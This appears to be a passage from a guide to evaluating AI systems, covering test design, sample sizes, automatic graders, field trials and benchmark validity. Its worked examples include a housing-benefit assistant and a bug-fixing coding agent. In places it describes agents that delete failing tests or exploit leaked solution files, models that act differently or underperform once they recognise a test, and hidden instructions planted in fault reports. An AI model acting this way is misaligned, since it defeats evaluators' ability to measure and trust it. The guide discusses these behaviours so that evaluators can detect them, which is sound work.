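3. What is the target? It may be a model, a product that contains the model, or the product together with the people who use it. Residents can leave out an important fact or misunderstand a correct answer, and a test of the model alone won't reveal that.
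4. What access does the evaluator have? A proof about a network needs the weights, while a customer may receive only text. A field trial needs real users and a way to learn what happened to them afterwards.
5. What does an error cost, and will anyone notice it? If users spot errors at once and can undo them, a modest test followed by close monitoring may be enough. An error that kills someone, or that nobody ever discovers, calls for strong evidence before launch.

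The answer to the second question usually rules out the most methods.

| Claim | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No form goes out with an unconfirmed income figure. | A proof |
| At most this often | At most 1 in 1,000 conversations about eligibility contains a wrong statement about it. | A large sample of realistic conversations |
| Better than the alternative | More eligible residents claim than with the present website. | A comparison between the two under the same conditions |
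| Able to | The agent can repair a fault in the payment software. | Success on unfamiliar tasks, after a serious attempt to get its best performance |
| Inclined to | The agent deletes tests that its code fails. | Observation across many ordinary tasks, without prompting the behaviour |

Some of these claims are easier to refute by testing than to prove, or the reverse. A single violation refutes the claim that a system never does something, but even a million tests without a violation don't prove it. One genuine success shows that a model can do something, but a hundred failures may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

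To address this problem, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends "capability elicitation" in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators. Evaluators adjust the task's wording, and settings such as reasoning effort, until the model performs at the level they want to measure.

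The same effort would spoil an evaluation of what a model is inclined to do. If testers keep rewording a request until an agent deletes a failing test, they learn that it can do this, but not whether it would in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, and the International Network points out that this may happen without any mention of it in the model's output.

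Two companies that offer the same model may compress it differently or set different limits on input length, and the International Network warns that the model's abilities can differ materially as a result. The city should therefore test the service its residents will use, since the developer's published score may come from a better version.

Most decisions need more than one method. It makes sense to start with the cheap ones and pay for trials only when a system has a chance of passing.

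### Nine methods and the claims they support

| Method | Claim it can support | What it needs | Main weakness | Systems it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A property holds for every input in a defined set | The weights or code, a formula and a verifier that can cope | Covers only what the formula expresses | Small networks with few inputs; hand-written guards |
| Benchmark | A model gets a certain share of a fixed set of tasks right, or more than a rival does | Tasks with dependable answers or grading | The tasks may not resemble the use, or the model may have seen them | Models on a shortlist |
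| Scenario simulation | The system fails at most this often in the simulated conditions | A simulator and realistic frequencies for each scenario | The simulator may be wrong about the world | Vehicles, aircraft, robots |
| Adversarial testing | Somebody can make the system fail in this way | Skilled testers, time and permission to attack | Gives no failure rate, and finding nothing proves little | Systems open to the public or to untrusted data |
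| Expert review | The outputs reviewed meet a professional standard | Qualified reviewers and agreed criteria | Slow, and experts disagree | Medical, legal and benefits advice |
| Agent task | An agent can finish this kind of job, and how consistently | An isolated copy of the working environment and a check on the result | The agent may find a shortcut that satisfies the check | Agents that use tools |
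| Controlled user study | People do a set task better or worse with the system | Participants and a comparison group | Volunteers and set tasks may differ from real life | Assistants and decision support |
| Field trial | The system improves real outcomes compared with current practice | A real setting, a comparison group and time | Slow, expensive, and its errors affect real people | Systems that have passed earlier tests |
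| Monitoring in use | How often known problems occur, and whether that is changing | Logs, complaints and someone who can act on them | Comes after the harm, and misses errors that nobody reports | Every system in service |

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, doesn't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, though people often read its results that way. Testers look for failures wherever they are easiest to find. If ten testers find 40 ways to make the housing-benefit assistant give wrong advice, residents might meet a wrong answer once in 20 conversations or once in 20,000. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends pairing this method with wider testing because attacks with single messages miss problems that emerge only over long use by different kinds of people. These problems include changes in how users behave, such as residents no longer reading official letters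 because they expect the assistant to explain everything.

Controlled user studies can help assess dangerous abilities. In an "uplift study", one group attempts a task with AI and another with what people already have, such as an internet search. Test scores may not show how much a model helps in practice, since a model that answers difficult chemistry questions correctly might give a novice little practical help, while one that does modestly might save the novice weeks. On 24 November 2026, NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, which is now the US government's term for AI in general.

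Several of the nine methods also don't specify who grades the answers. Using a language model as the grader makes it cheap to run thousands of tests, but the International Network warns that evaluators may then start to favour qualities that a machine can easily score. It wants them to decide explicitly whether to automate, and to check the automatic grades against human judgements. For the city, a program could easily check whether a reply mentions the right form, but it is more important, and harder to automate, to check whether the reply would mislead a tired parent.

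### A question that only a field trial could answer

A hospital that wants AI to help read mammograms could first test the software on stored images from women whose diagnoses the hospital already knows. This would quickly rule out bad software, but it would not show whether the hospital's screening would improve, because the test would not measure how radiologists respond to the software. They might overrule it when it is right or trust it when it is wrong.

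*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

The researchers had to wait to calculate these percentages, because a cancer that screening misses is discovered only when the woman is diagnosed later. The trial therefore also had to count the cancers diagnosed between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

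The second result matters because the increase in cancers found at screening can be much larger than the drop in cancers that surface later. If the two groups were the same size, then for every 100 cancers that surfaced between screenings in the group without AI, screening had already caught about 282 (73.8% of 382). In the AI group, 88 surfaced between screenings and screening had caught about 363. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer surfaced before the next screening.

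The next screening would probably have caught many of the others, and earlier treatment may help those women. But some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. The researchers would have to follow the women for longer to find out how many there are of each.

Even a very large trial may compare the software with only one alternative. In Sweden, that was a pair of radiologists, and a hospital where one radiologist reads each image would start from a different detection rate. The claim a hospital needs to establish also depends on its aim. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to a report by the news site ecancer (2026). A hospital with too few radiologists might accept the software on the weaker claim that it misses no more cancers than they do now.

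Field trials also take so long that the maker may have replaced the software by the time the results arrive, so they are a poor way to choose between products that change every few months. A field trial is worth the wait when the benefit depends on how people respond to the system and appears only later, as long as earlier tests have shown that serious harm is unlikely.

### What the current guidance covers

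NIST's outline lists budget, time, skills and technical limits as constraints on the choice of evaluation method. It doesn't specify which method to use for a given objective, because methods are changing too quickly. An appendix would list common methods with their inputs, strengths and weaknesses. The outline also encourages combining methods, for example by interviewing users first and then building a benchmark around what they need.

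NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft from August 2026, also known as NIST AI 200-2, goes further into how to put such a combination together. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages:

1. Articulate and organise: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
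2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate: it works out what the results mean for the decision.

The resulting assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. As NIST describes it, the system goes through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, and the Blocks relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the invented housing-benefit assistant, an Event might be an afternoon when residents bring their own questions, a Tool might be a scoring sheet for the benefit officers, and a Block might be the correctness of statements about eligibility. The same afternoon could also supply data on whether residents understood the answers.

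In January 2026, NIST published more detailed draft guidance on a single method, automated benchmarks. It announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft explains to technical staff how to choose and run benchmarks, and how to analyse and report the results. NIST says that benchmarks can't meet every objective but may be useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

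The International Network builds on that draft and gives more help with capability elicitation, but it covers less ground. It assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests, and it leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret the results. It also excludes the following:

- adversarial testing of a system's safeguards
- agents, although it considers much of its advice relevant to them
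- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- tests of what a model is inclined to do
- uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, a newer approach that it describes as an emerging field

These exclusions are reasonable for a short guide, but they include most of what the city needs to test its assistant on local benefit rules. The guide would be more useful earlier, when the city is comparing language models. The city could look for existing tests of Polish and Bengali, read some of the questions, and discard any test on which all the models score too high to tell them apart.

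Most of this guidance is provisional. The comment period for the benchmark draft closed on 31 March 2026, and the International Network still cited it as a draft in July. The comment period for the TEVV-Athlon closed on 6 October. NIST intends to offer the outlined standard to the committee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and expects the text to change there.

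ISO and IEC have a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems. Other parts cover red teaming and verification and validation analysis. An evaluator who has to follow a recognised standard can start with Part 2, but should check the status of the other parts before citing them in a contract.

### Reliability as a separate objective

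NIST's benchmark draft concentrates on what models can do. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a group of researchers argue that this is not enough and that evaluators should measure reliability as well. They divide it into four properties:

- Consistency: the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: it copes with rephrased instructions, rearranged data and tools that stop responding.
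- Predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: it keeps to its limits, and its failures do little damage.

Consistency matters as well as the average success rate. For example, two hypothetical coding agents each attempt 100 tasks five times and succeed in 70% of their attempts. The first always solves the same 70 tasks and always fails the other 30, so engineers can find out what those 30 have in common and keep the agent away from them. The second has a 70% chance of success on every attempt at every task. It succeeds all five times on only about 17 tasks (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168), and nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail.

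But the less consistent agent is sometimes the better choice. If a program can check each result automatically, the engineers can let the second agent try each task up to five times, and at least one attempt will succeed on 99.8% of tasks. The first agent will still fail the same 30 tasks. Consistency matters most where checking takes a lot of time or money, or where a failed attempt does damage.

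The Princeton University researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled a broken connection well but failed when someone reworded the same request. In a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers found this by reading the full record of each run, because final accuracy scores would not have revealed it.

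The researchers describe the four properties as independent of capability. That can't be entirely right, because an agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, so at least consistency has to improve as accuracy approaches 100%. The models they tested are also at least a year old.

Newer results suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, grouped into families of four closely related ones. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

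Small, scattered errors would produce much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes spread at random, gets four out of four right only 89% of the time. The result is still a useful warning to a company whose agent has to complete a long series of steps, because a 97% score sounds much safer than it is.

Repeated runs multiply the cost of testing, so how much reliability evidence to collect depends on the decision it will inform. The Princeton University researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person checks the agent's work, from automation, where nobody does. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for augmentation but not for automation.

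Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and an engineer catches 80 of the faulty ones, so 20 get through. If the engineer becomes careless after weeks of good suggestions and catches only half, 50 get through. The company therefore needs evidence about the engineer's checking as well as the agent's accuracy.

### Tailored and standard tests

With the TEVV-Athlon, NIST largely favours letting organisations design their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the body that coordinates US standards, contrasts the framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this flexibility is a large part of the framework's value. He expects auditors and executives to press for a fixed procedure, and fears that completing it would then matter more than learning about the system.

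The main argument for a tailored test is that it can match how the system will be used. A language model could lead every public ranking and still give a Polish-speaking student the wrong answer about housing benefit, because none of the rankings covers such questions.

Standard tests let buyers compare products. If one supplier reports 97% on its own test and another reports 94% on a different one, the city can't tell which product is better. Tailored tests are also easy to skew. A supplier that writes its own test can drop the questions its product fails, perhaps sincerely believing that they were unclear. This is much harder to do with a test that other people wrote and rivals have also taken.

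Standard tests can go wrong because developers can train towards them. Marks reports that NIST's draft warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it a target.

Standard tests are also retired quickly. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed nine tests in the company's current index of model ability and 14 that it had retired. The current tests include version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a coding test, and the retired ones include version 2.1. A buyer can't directly compare scores from the two versions.

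One remedy is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on data they can't have seen in advance, starting with models that process both images and text. A blind test keeps the comparison fair and makes it harder to train for the questions, but it can't show whether the city's residents will get the right advice.

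Standard tests are good for deciding which models to examine further, but the decision to launch should rest on a tailored test. To make that test harder to manipulate, the city can write the questions and set the passing score before it sees any results, and keep both from the supplier. Researchers call the first step preregistration, and the International Network considers it best practice. Cities that apply the same national benefit rules could also share a private set of questions and each add some on local matters. This would let them compare results and split the cost.

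### Choosing methods for four systems

Suppose a regulator must decide whether an aircraft may use the ACAS Xu networks in place of the lookup tables. The regulator would need to know that certain dangerous advisories never occur and that collisions are no more likely than with the tables. Because an error could kill people, and the evaluators have both the weights and the tables, they should prove the properties that can be written as formulas, compare the networks' outputs with the table entries, and simulate millions of encounters. They should then repeat part of the comparison on the aircraft's own computer.

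A team evaluating a collision-avoidance network can reject adversarial testing by people, because a verifier searches for counterexamples more thoroughly. The team also can't use the verification competition as a benchmark, because it ranks verifiers rather than collision-avoidance networks.

A field trial would be too weak to be the main evidence. In the simulations by Julian and colleagues, about 1.45 in 10,000 encounters ended in a near mid-air collision. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 real encounters would have an 86% chance of producing none. A system with three times that rate would still have a 65% chance of producing none, so the trial results would hardly distinguish the two systems. A trial could still reveal practical problems, such as faulty sensor readings, once the stronger evidence has been gathered.

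SMIRK's developers rule out any use in a real vehicle, so suppose that a manufacturer has built a similar braking system and wants to know whether it is ready for a test track. The claims to test are that its rate of missed pedestrians stays within a stated limit in each set of conditions, and that it seldom brakes unnecessarily. The target of the evaluation is the whole system, because the car has to stop in time. Scenario simulation fits best, with separate results for night, rain and unusual clothing. An automatic search, a form of adversarial testing, can then look for scenes in which the system fails.

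The manufacturer should give little weight to a benchmark of pedestrian photographs, because a detection that comes half a second late would still count as fully correct. At 70 km/h, a car travels almost 10 metres in that time. The manufacturer should still test the detector on some real photographs, since good results on simulated images may not carry over. Trials should start on a track with dummies. A trial on public roads is unacceptable at this stage because pedestrians would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

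In the invented housing-benefit example, the council is deciding whether to open the assistant to residents. It needs to know that wrong statements about eligibility stay below 1 in 1,000 conversations, and eventually that more eligible residents claim the benefit than before. The council sees only the text its supplier's model produces and has no formula that defines a wrong statement, so it can't use proof except on the small program that guards the application form. General benchmarks can help the council choose a model, but they can't justify launching the assistant.

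Expert review is the main method here. Benefit officers would grade replies to realistic questions in English, Polish and Bengali. A language model could sort the replies first if the officers check that it doesn't overlook errors. A few days of adversarial testing should show whether a resident can get the assistant to promise a payment.

The city should also run a small user study. It could give each volunteer the details of an imaginary household, have half the volunteers use the assistant and the other half use the current website and telephone line, and then ask them all whether the household qualifies. If the assistant's replies are correct but many volunteers still get the answer wrong, the city has a problem that the officers' grades would not show.

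After that, the council could open the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the city's neighbourhoods and compare the numbers of successful and refused claims in the two halves. Anyone can open a website, so the assistant would have to ask for a postcode to limit access to those neighbourhoods. This trial could reveal an error that monitoring would probably miss. If the assistant wrongly turns away enough eligible families, the neighbourhoods that have it will have fewer successful claims than they should.

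The fourth case is a hypothetical company that wants a coding agent to fix bugs in its payment software. It must decide whether the agent will suggest changes for an engineer to approve or deploy changes itself. The company needs to know which bugs the agent can fix, how consistently it fixes them, and whether it tends to take shortcuts.

Agent tasks suit all three questions. The company can use an isolated copy of the software to recreate faults that its engineers repaired recently, preferably after the model's training ended. The agent should try to repair each fault several times, with reworded instructions and an occasional tool failure. The International Network warns that models sometimes remove failing tests or find a solution file left in the environment, so a passing test suite isn't enough to count as success. Evaluators should also read the records of some runs and have engineers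 review the repairs.

The company also needs adversarial testing, because customers can write fault reports and a report might contain hidden instructions for the agent. If the company hopes the agent will save time, it can randomly assign faults to engineers with and without the agent and compare the total hours, including time spent checking and correcting the agent's work.

Public coding benchmarks are useful for choosing which agents to try, but their tasks come from other software, so they aren't enough to decide whether this agent should be allowed to change this system. Even without a proof about the agent's behaviour, the company can guarantee a limit on the worst outcome by giving the agent no access to the live payment database. If the agent then does well for several months while its repairs require an engineer's approval, the company will have much better evidence for deciding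 which kinds of repair no longer need it.

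## Designing tests whose results support the claim

The council wants to check the claim that at most 1 in 1,000 conversations about eligibility contains a wrong statement. It plans to have benefit officers grade realistic conversations, but it still has to decide how many. Finding no mistakes in 100 conversations would be weak evidence for the claim, because an assistant that gets 1 conversation in 50 wrong would have a 13% chance of the same result.

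### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs. If the runs are independent, so that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another any more or less likely, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants n to be large enough that a system with this failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

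Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives a close enough estimate of the number of tests needed without a failure. The council therefore needs about 3,000 conversations with no wrong statements about eligibility.

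The 95% means that an assistant that misses the threshold would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean, as people often assume, that an assistant that has passed is 95% likely to meet the threshold. If suppliers submitted 20 assistants that all just missed the threshold, about one would still pass.

The test can also fail good systems. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the rate the council allows, would get through 2,995 conversations without a mistake only 22% of the time. The council could instead run a longer test and allow a few mistakes. Up to three mistakes in about 7,750 conversations would support the same claim. An assistant with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass this longer test 99% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. But the council has to choose a test before it starts, because if it switches from the short test to the long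 one after the first mistake, bad assistants get two chances to pass.

### When the runs are not independent or not realistic

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the evaluators draw them from real use. Suppose the council's staff describe 100 households and have a language model reword each one's question 30 times, giving 3,000 conversations. The assistant will probably get all 30 versions of a student's question right or all 30 wrong, depending on whether it understands the rule on students. If this holds for every household, the staff have run only 100 independent tests, and 100 successes only support the claim that the error rate is below 3%. The staff would do better to describe more households and reword each question fewer times.

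A test can also miss mistakes because its questions are unrealistic. Staff who know the rules tend to write questions that state the income, rent and household size, but residents leave things out. Suppose the assistant makes a mistake in 1 in 5,000 conversations with complete details and 1 in 200 with incomplete details. It would have a 55% chance of passing a test of 2,995 complete conversations, and making that test ten times longer still wouldn't measure how it handles incomplete ones.

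Before launch, the council has no real conversations to draw from. The closest substitute is probably a random sample of questions from its telephone line, with names and addresses removed. People may type differently from how they talk, so the council should repeat part of the test with messages from a small pilot.

The threshold also applies to each language separately, so the council needs 2,995 conversations each in English, Polish and Bengali, or 8,985 in all. If two officers each spend five minutes on every conversation, grading takes about 1,500 hours.

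### What an automatic grader adds and misses

A language model could read the conversations first and flag the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches 95% of the conversations that contain a wrong statement and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a wrong statement, about 3 in a sample of 3,000 will be bad, and the model will probably catch them all. It will also flag about 30 of the 2,997 good ones, so about 3 of its roughly 33 flags will be real errors.

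If the council counted every flag as an error, it would estimate the error rate at 11 in 1,000, eleven times the true rate. The grader is rarely wrong about a conversation, but good conversations are so much more common than bad ones that its false alarms far outnumber the real errors.

The officers can fix this by checking the flagged conversations, which means reading 33 instead of 3,000. The grader will still miss some errors, so the chance that a conversation contains an error and the grader catches it is 0.95 × p. The council therefore has to put 0.00095 into the formula instead of 0.001. This raises the number of conversations it needs without a confirmed error from 2,995 to 3,152, a small increase compared with the reading it saves.

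All this depends on the grader's 95% catch rate. If the grader catches only half of the subtler errors, such as a missing exception, the council needs 5,990 conversations to make the same claim about those errors. The officers can't easily find the catch rate by rereading conversations that the grader passed, because even 1,000 of them would probably contain no errors. Instead, they can insert errors into correct replies and count how many the grader flags. Real mistakes from earlier versions of the assistant are better test material than invented ones. The council should also avoid using the assistant's own model as the grader, since the flaw that caused an error may also make the grader miss it.

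### Failures too rare to test for

To claim a failure rate ten times lower, an evaluator needs about ten times as many runs, and for some systems the number becomes impractical. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, the computer would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

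Butler and Finelli also looked at whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they fix. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Expecting such a trend from a learned system would be optimistic, since retraining can introduce new errors.

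Engineers who hope to get around the problem with redundancy need evidence that the redundant programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together only once in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm that independence by experiment at such low rates. Their objection seems at least as strong for two pedestrian detectors trained on similar images, since a figure that is hard for one to detect is probably hard for the other.

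Testing is more feasible for systems that rarely have to act. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, but few life-critical systems receive inputs so rarely.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does similar calculations for driverless cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles of driving. The table gives the number of test miles that would support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

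| Claim about the cars | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if the test produces none | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row must also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars would kill fewer people.

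### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several US cities by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less common, and both differences are too large to be due to chance.

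Waymo still doesn't report a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, even zero deaths would give just under 95% confidence that the cars' death rate was lower than the human rate, so their warning about deaths has held up well. For injuries, they expected the necessary mileage to be impractical unless the cars were much safer than human drivers, and Waymo's cars were much safer. But Waymo collected most of the evidence while the cars were already carrying passengers, so it could not have used that evidence to decide whether to release them.

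A comparison like this depends on an accurate crash rate for human drivers. Waymo has to report every crash with an injury, while the police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo raises the human rate to account for these unreported crashes. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower, so the adjustment can't explain the result.

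Other limits are harder to check with arithmetic. The analysis leaves out freeways and covers cities with hardly any snow. It accounts for where in a city the cars drive, but not the time of day. It also combines many versions of Waymo's software, so it measures their average and can't show whether last month's update made the cars better or worse.

An independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result for injuries. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found an 81% reduction in injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%, though this figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they had to decide from written reports which crashes a person would have reported. The reduction in these crashes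 was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, the cars crashed slightly more often than people did. Because the results vary so much between cities, Waymo's overall figure may not apply in a new one.

Counting miles also ignores what engineers knew about a car before it was driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. That earlier confidence can greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose the housing-benefit assistant has an error rate of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and it handles 1,000 conversations without a mistake. If earlier evidence had made the council 90% confident in the lower rate, it should now be 96% confident, but if it had been only 10% confident, it should now be 23% confident. The post warns that strong claims remain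 hard to prove even with this approach. The approach also gives a supplier a reason to exaggerate its earlier evidence, so an evaluator should ask to see that evidence.

### The questions on the test and the questions left out

Companies often publish a benchmark score as a single percentage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that such a score can stand for. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

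Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets the same 160 right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%. But if the 200 questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%. Narrowing that range requires more questions from the pool, because rerunning the same 200 would give the same result.

Suppose a different model has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly on each attempt. One run leaves about the same uncertainty, but ten runs narrow the range to 78%–82%. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to find out whether a model's results vary more between questions or between attempts at the same question.

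Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three well-known benchmarks. According to NIST, which published the research, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A significantly higher benchmark score therefore may not give a buyer good reason to expect a model to do better on new questions.

The researchers also tried a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It predicts results from estimates of each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. If its assumptions are right, it gives narrower ranges from the same data. It can also be used to study the questions. In one set of difficult science questions, the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The council should therefore not assume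 that its assistant will be safe on questions officers consider easy.

In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results varied less when they repeated the same table problem than when they repeated the same logic problem, but varied more from one table problem to the next than from one logic problem to the next. For a more precise score, an evaluator would do better to write more table problems and repeat the logic problems more often.

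Generalised accuracy still covers only questions similar to those on the test. If the council's officers wrote all the questions, even a perfect statistical analysis would show only how accurately the assistant answers questions that officers write.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend it to measure. It has external validity if its results carry over to real use. According to the International Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

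Suppose a supplier tests the assistant with 500 multiple-choice questions about housing benefit and calls the score "quality of advice". The test may measure knowledge of the rules quite well, but it doesn't measure advice. Residents don't give the assistant four possible answers to choose from, and good advice often begins by asking about something the resident left out. Renaming the score "knowledge of the rules" would improve its construct validity, even if the questions stayed the same.

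A test can also mix several abilities. If a question requires the assistant to add up three sources of income and then apply a rule, a wrong answer may be due to the addition. The International Network recommends measuring these abilities separately, or at least making sure they don't distort the result.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found common weaknesses in how the articles defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the articles used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest had little way to tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck. The other 84% may still have ranked the models correctly, and a large difference on a large test may not need a formal analysis. But buyers can't assume that a benchmark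 from a respected conference comes with one. The paper also offers a checklist for people who build new benchmarks.

Evaluators can check construct validity with data as well as by argument. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from the social sciences, convergent and discriminant validity, to 56 benchmarks. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests that measure the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't agree too closely with scores on tests that measure something else. The council could compare ten models on its own eligibility test, on a general reading test and in conversations graded by officers. If the eligibility scores correlated strongly with the reading scores but only weakly with the officers' grades, the test would probably be measuring how well the models read.

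### Scores that make a system look better than it is

Leaked questions usually raise a score. Suppose a model would get 70% on questions it had never seen, but a fifth of the questions and their answers were in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76%. Evaluators can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and comparing the two scores. They can also keep the questions from the developers, as NIST does in its blind tests.

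The International Network warns that training a model on a benchmark's format can raise its score even if the model has never seen the questions. Searching the training data for text copied from the benchmark would not detect this.

Tuning to the test has the same effect, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 200 questions. If all 20 have a true accuracy of 80% and differ only by luck, the best will score about 85%. Repeated attempts also weaken pass-or-fail tests. An assistant just below the council's threshold has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh questions. The council should count the attempts and ask the supplier how many it made in private.

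A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human baseline was 0.92. Today's models are much more capable and may well exceed that baseline.

A model's ability to recognise evaluations matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 1% of the tasks it judges to be evaluations and 6% of the tasks it judges to be real work. If it recognises 90% of the evaluators' tasks, they will measure a rate of 1.5%. If it mistakes 10% of its real work for evaluations, the rate in service will be 5.5%. On a test of dangerous abilities, a model might instead perform worse than it could, which would make its score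 too low and the evaluators again too optimistic about safety.

The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real use, for example by replaying real tasks with private details removed. Evaluators can also check whether people or another model can pick out the test tasks, then rewrite those that are easy to spot. Evaluators with access to the model's weights can look for a pattern in its internal values that is associated with being tested, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, the original score was probably too favourable. If nothing changes, they may have found the wrong pattern.

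A model is less likely to behave differently under test when the conversation is about housing benefit, and extra care won't help it apply a rule it hasn't learned. But if it answers more carefully when a question looks like a test, it could still do slightly worse with residents than in the test. Once the assistant is in service, the council can check for this by mixing test questions into real conversations and having officers grade both without knowing which is which.

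### Scores that hide differences or err in either direction

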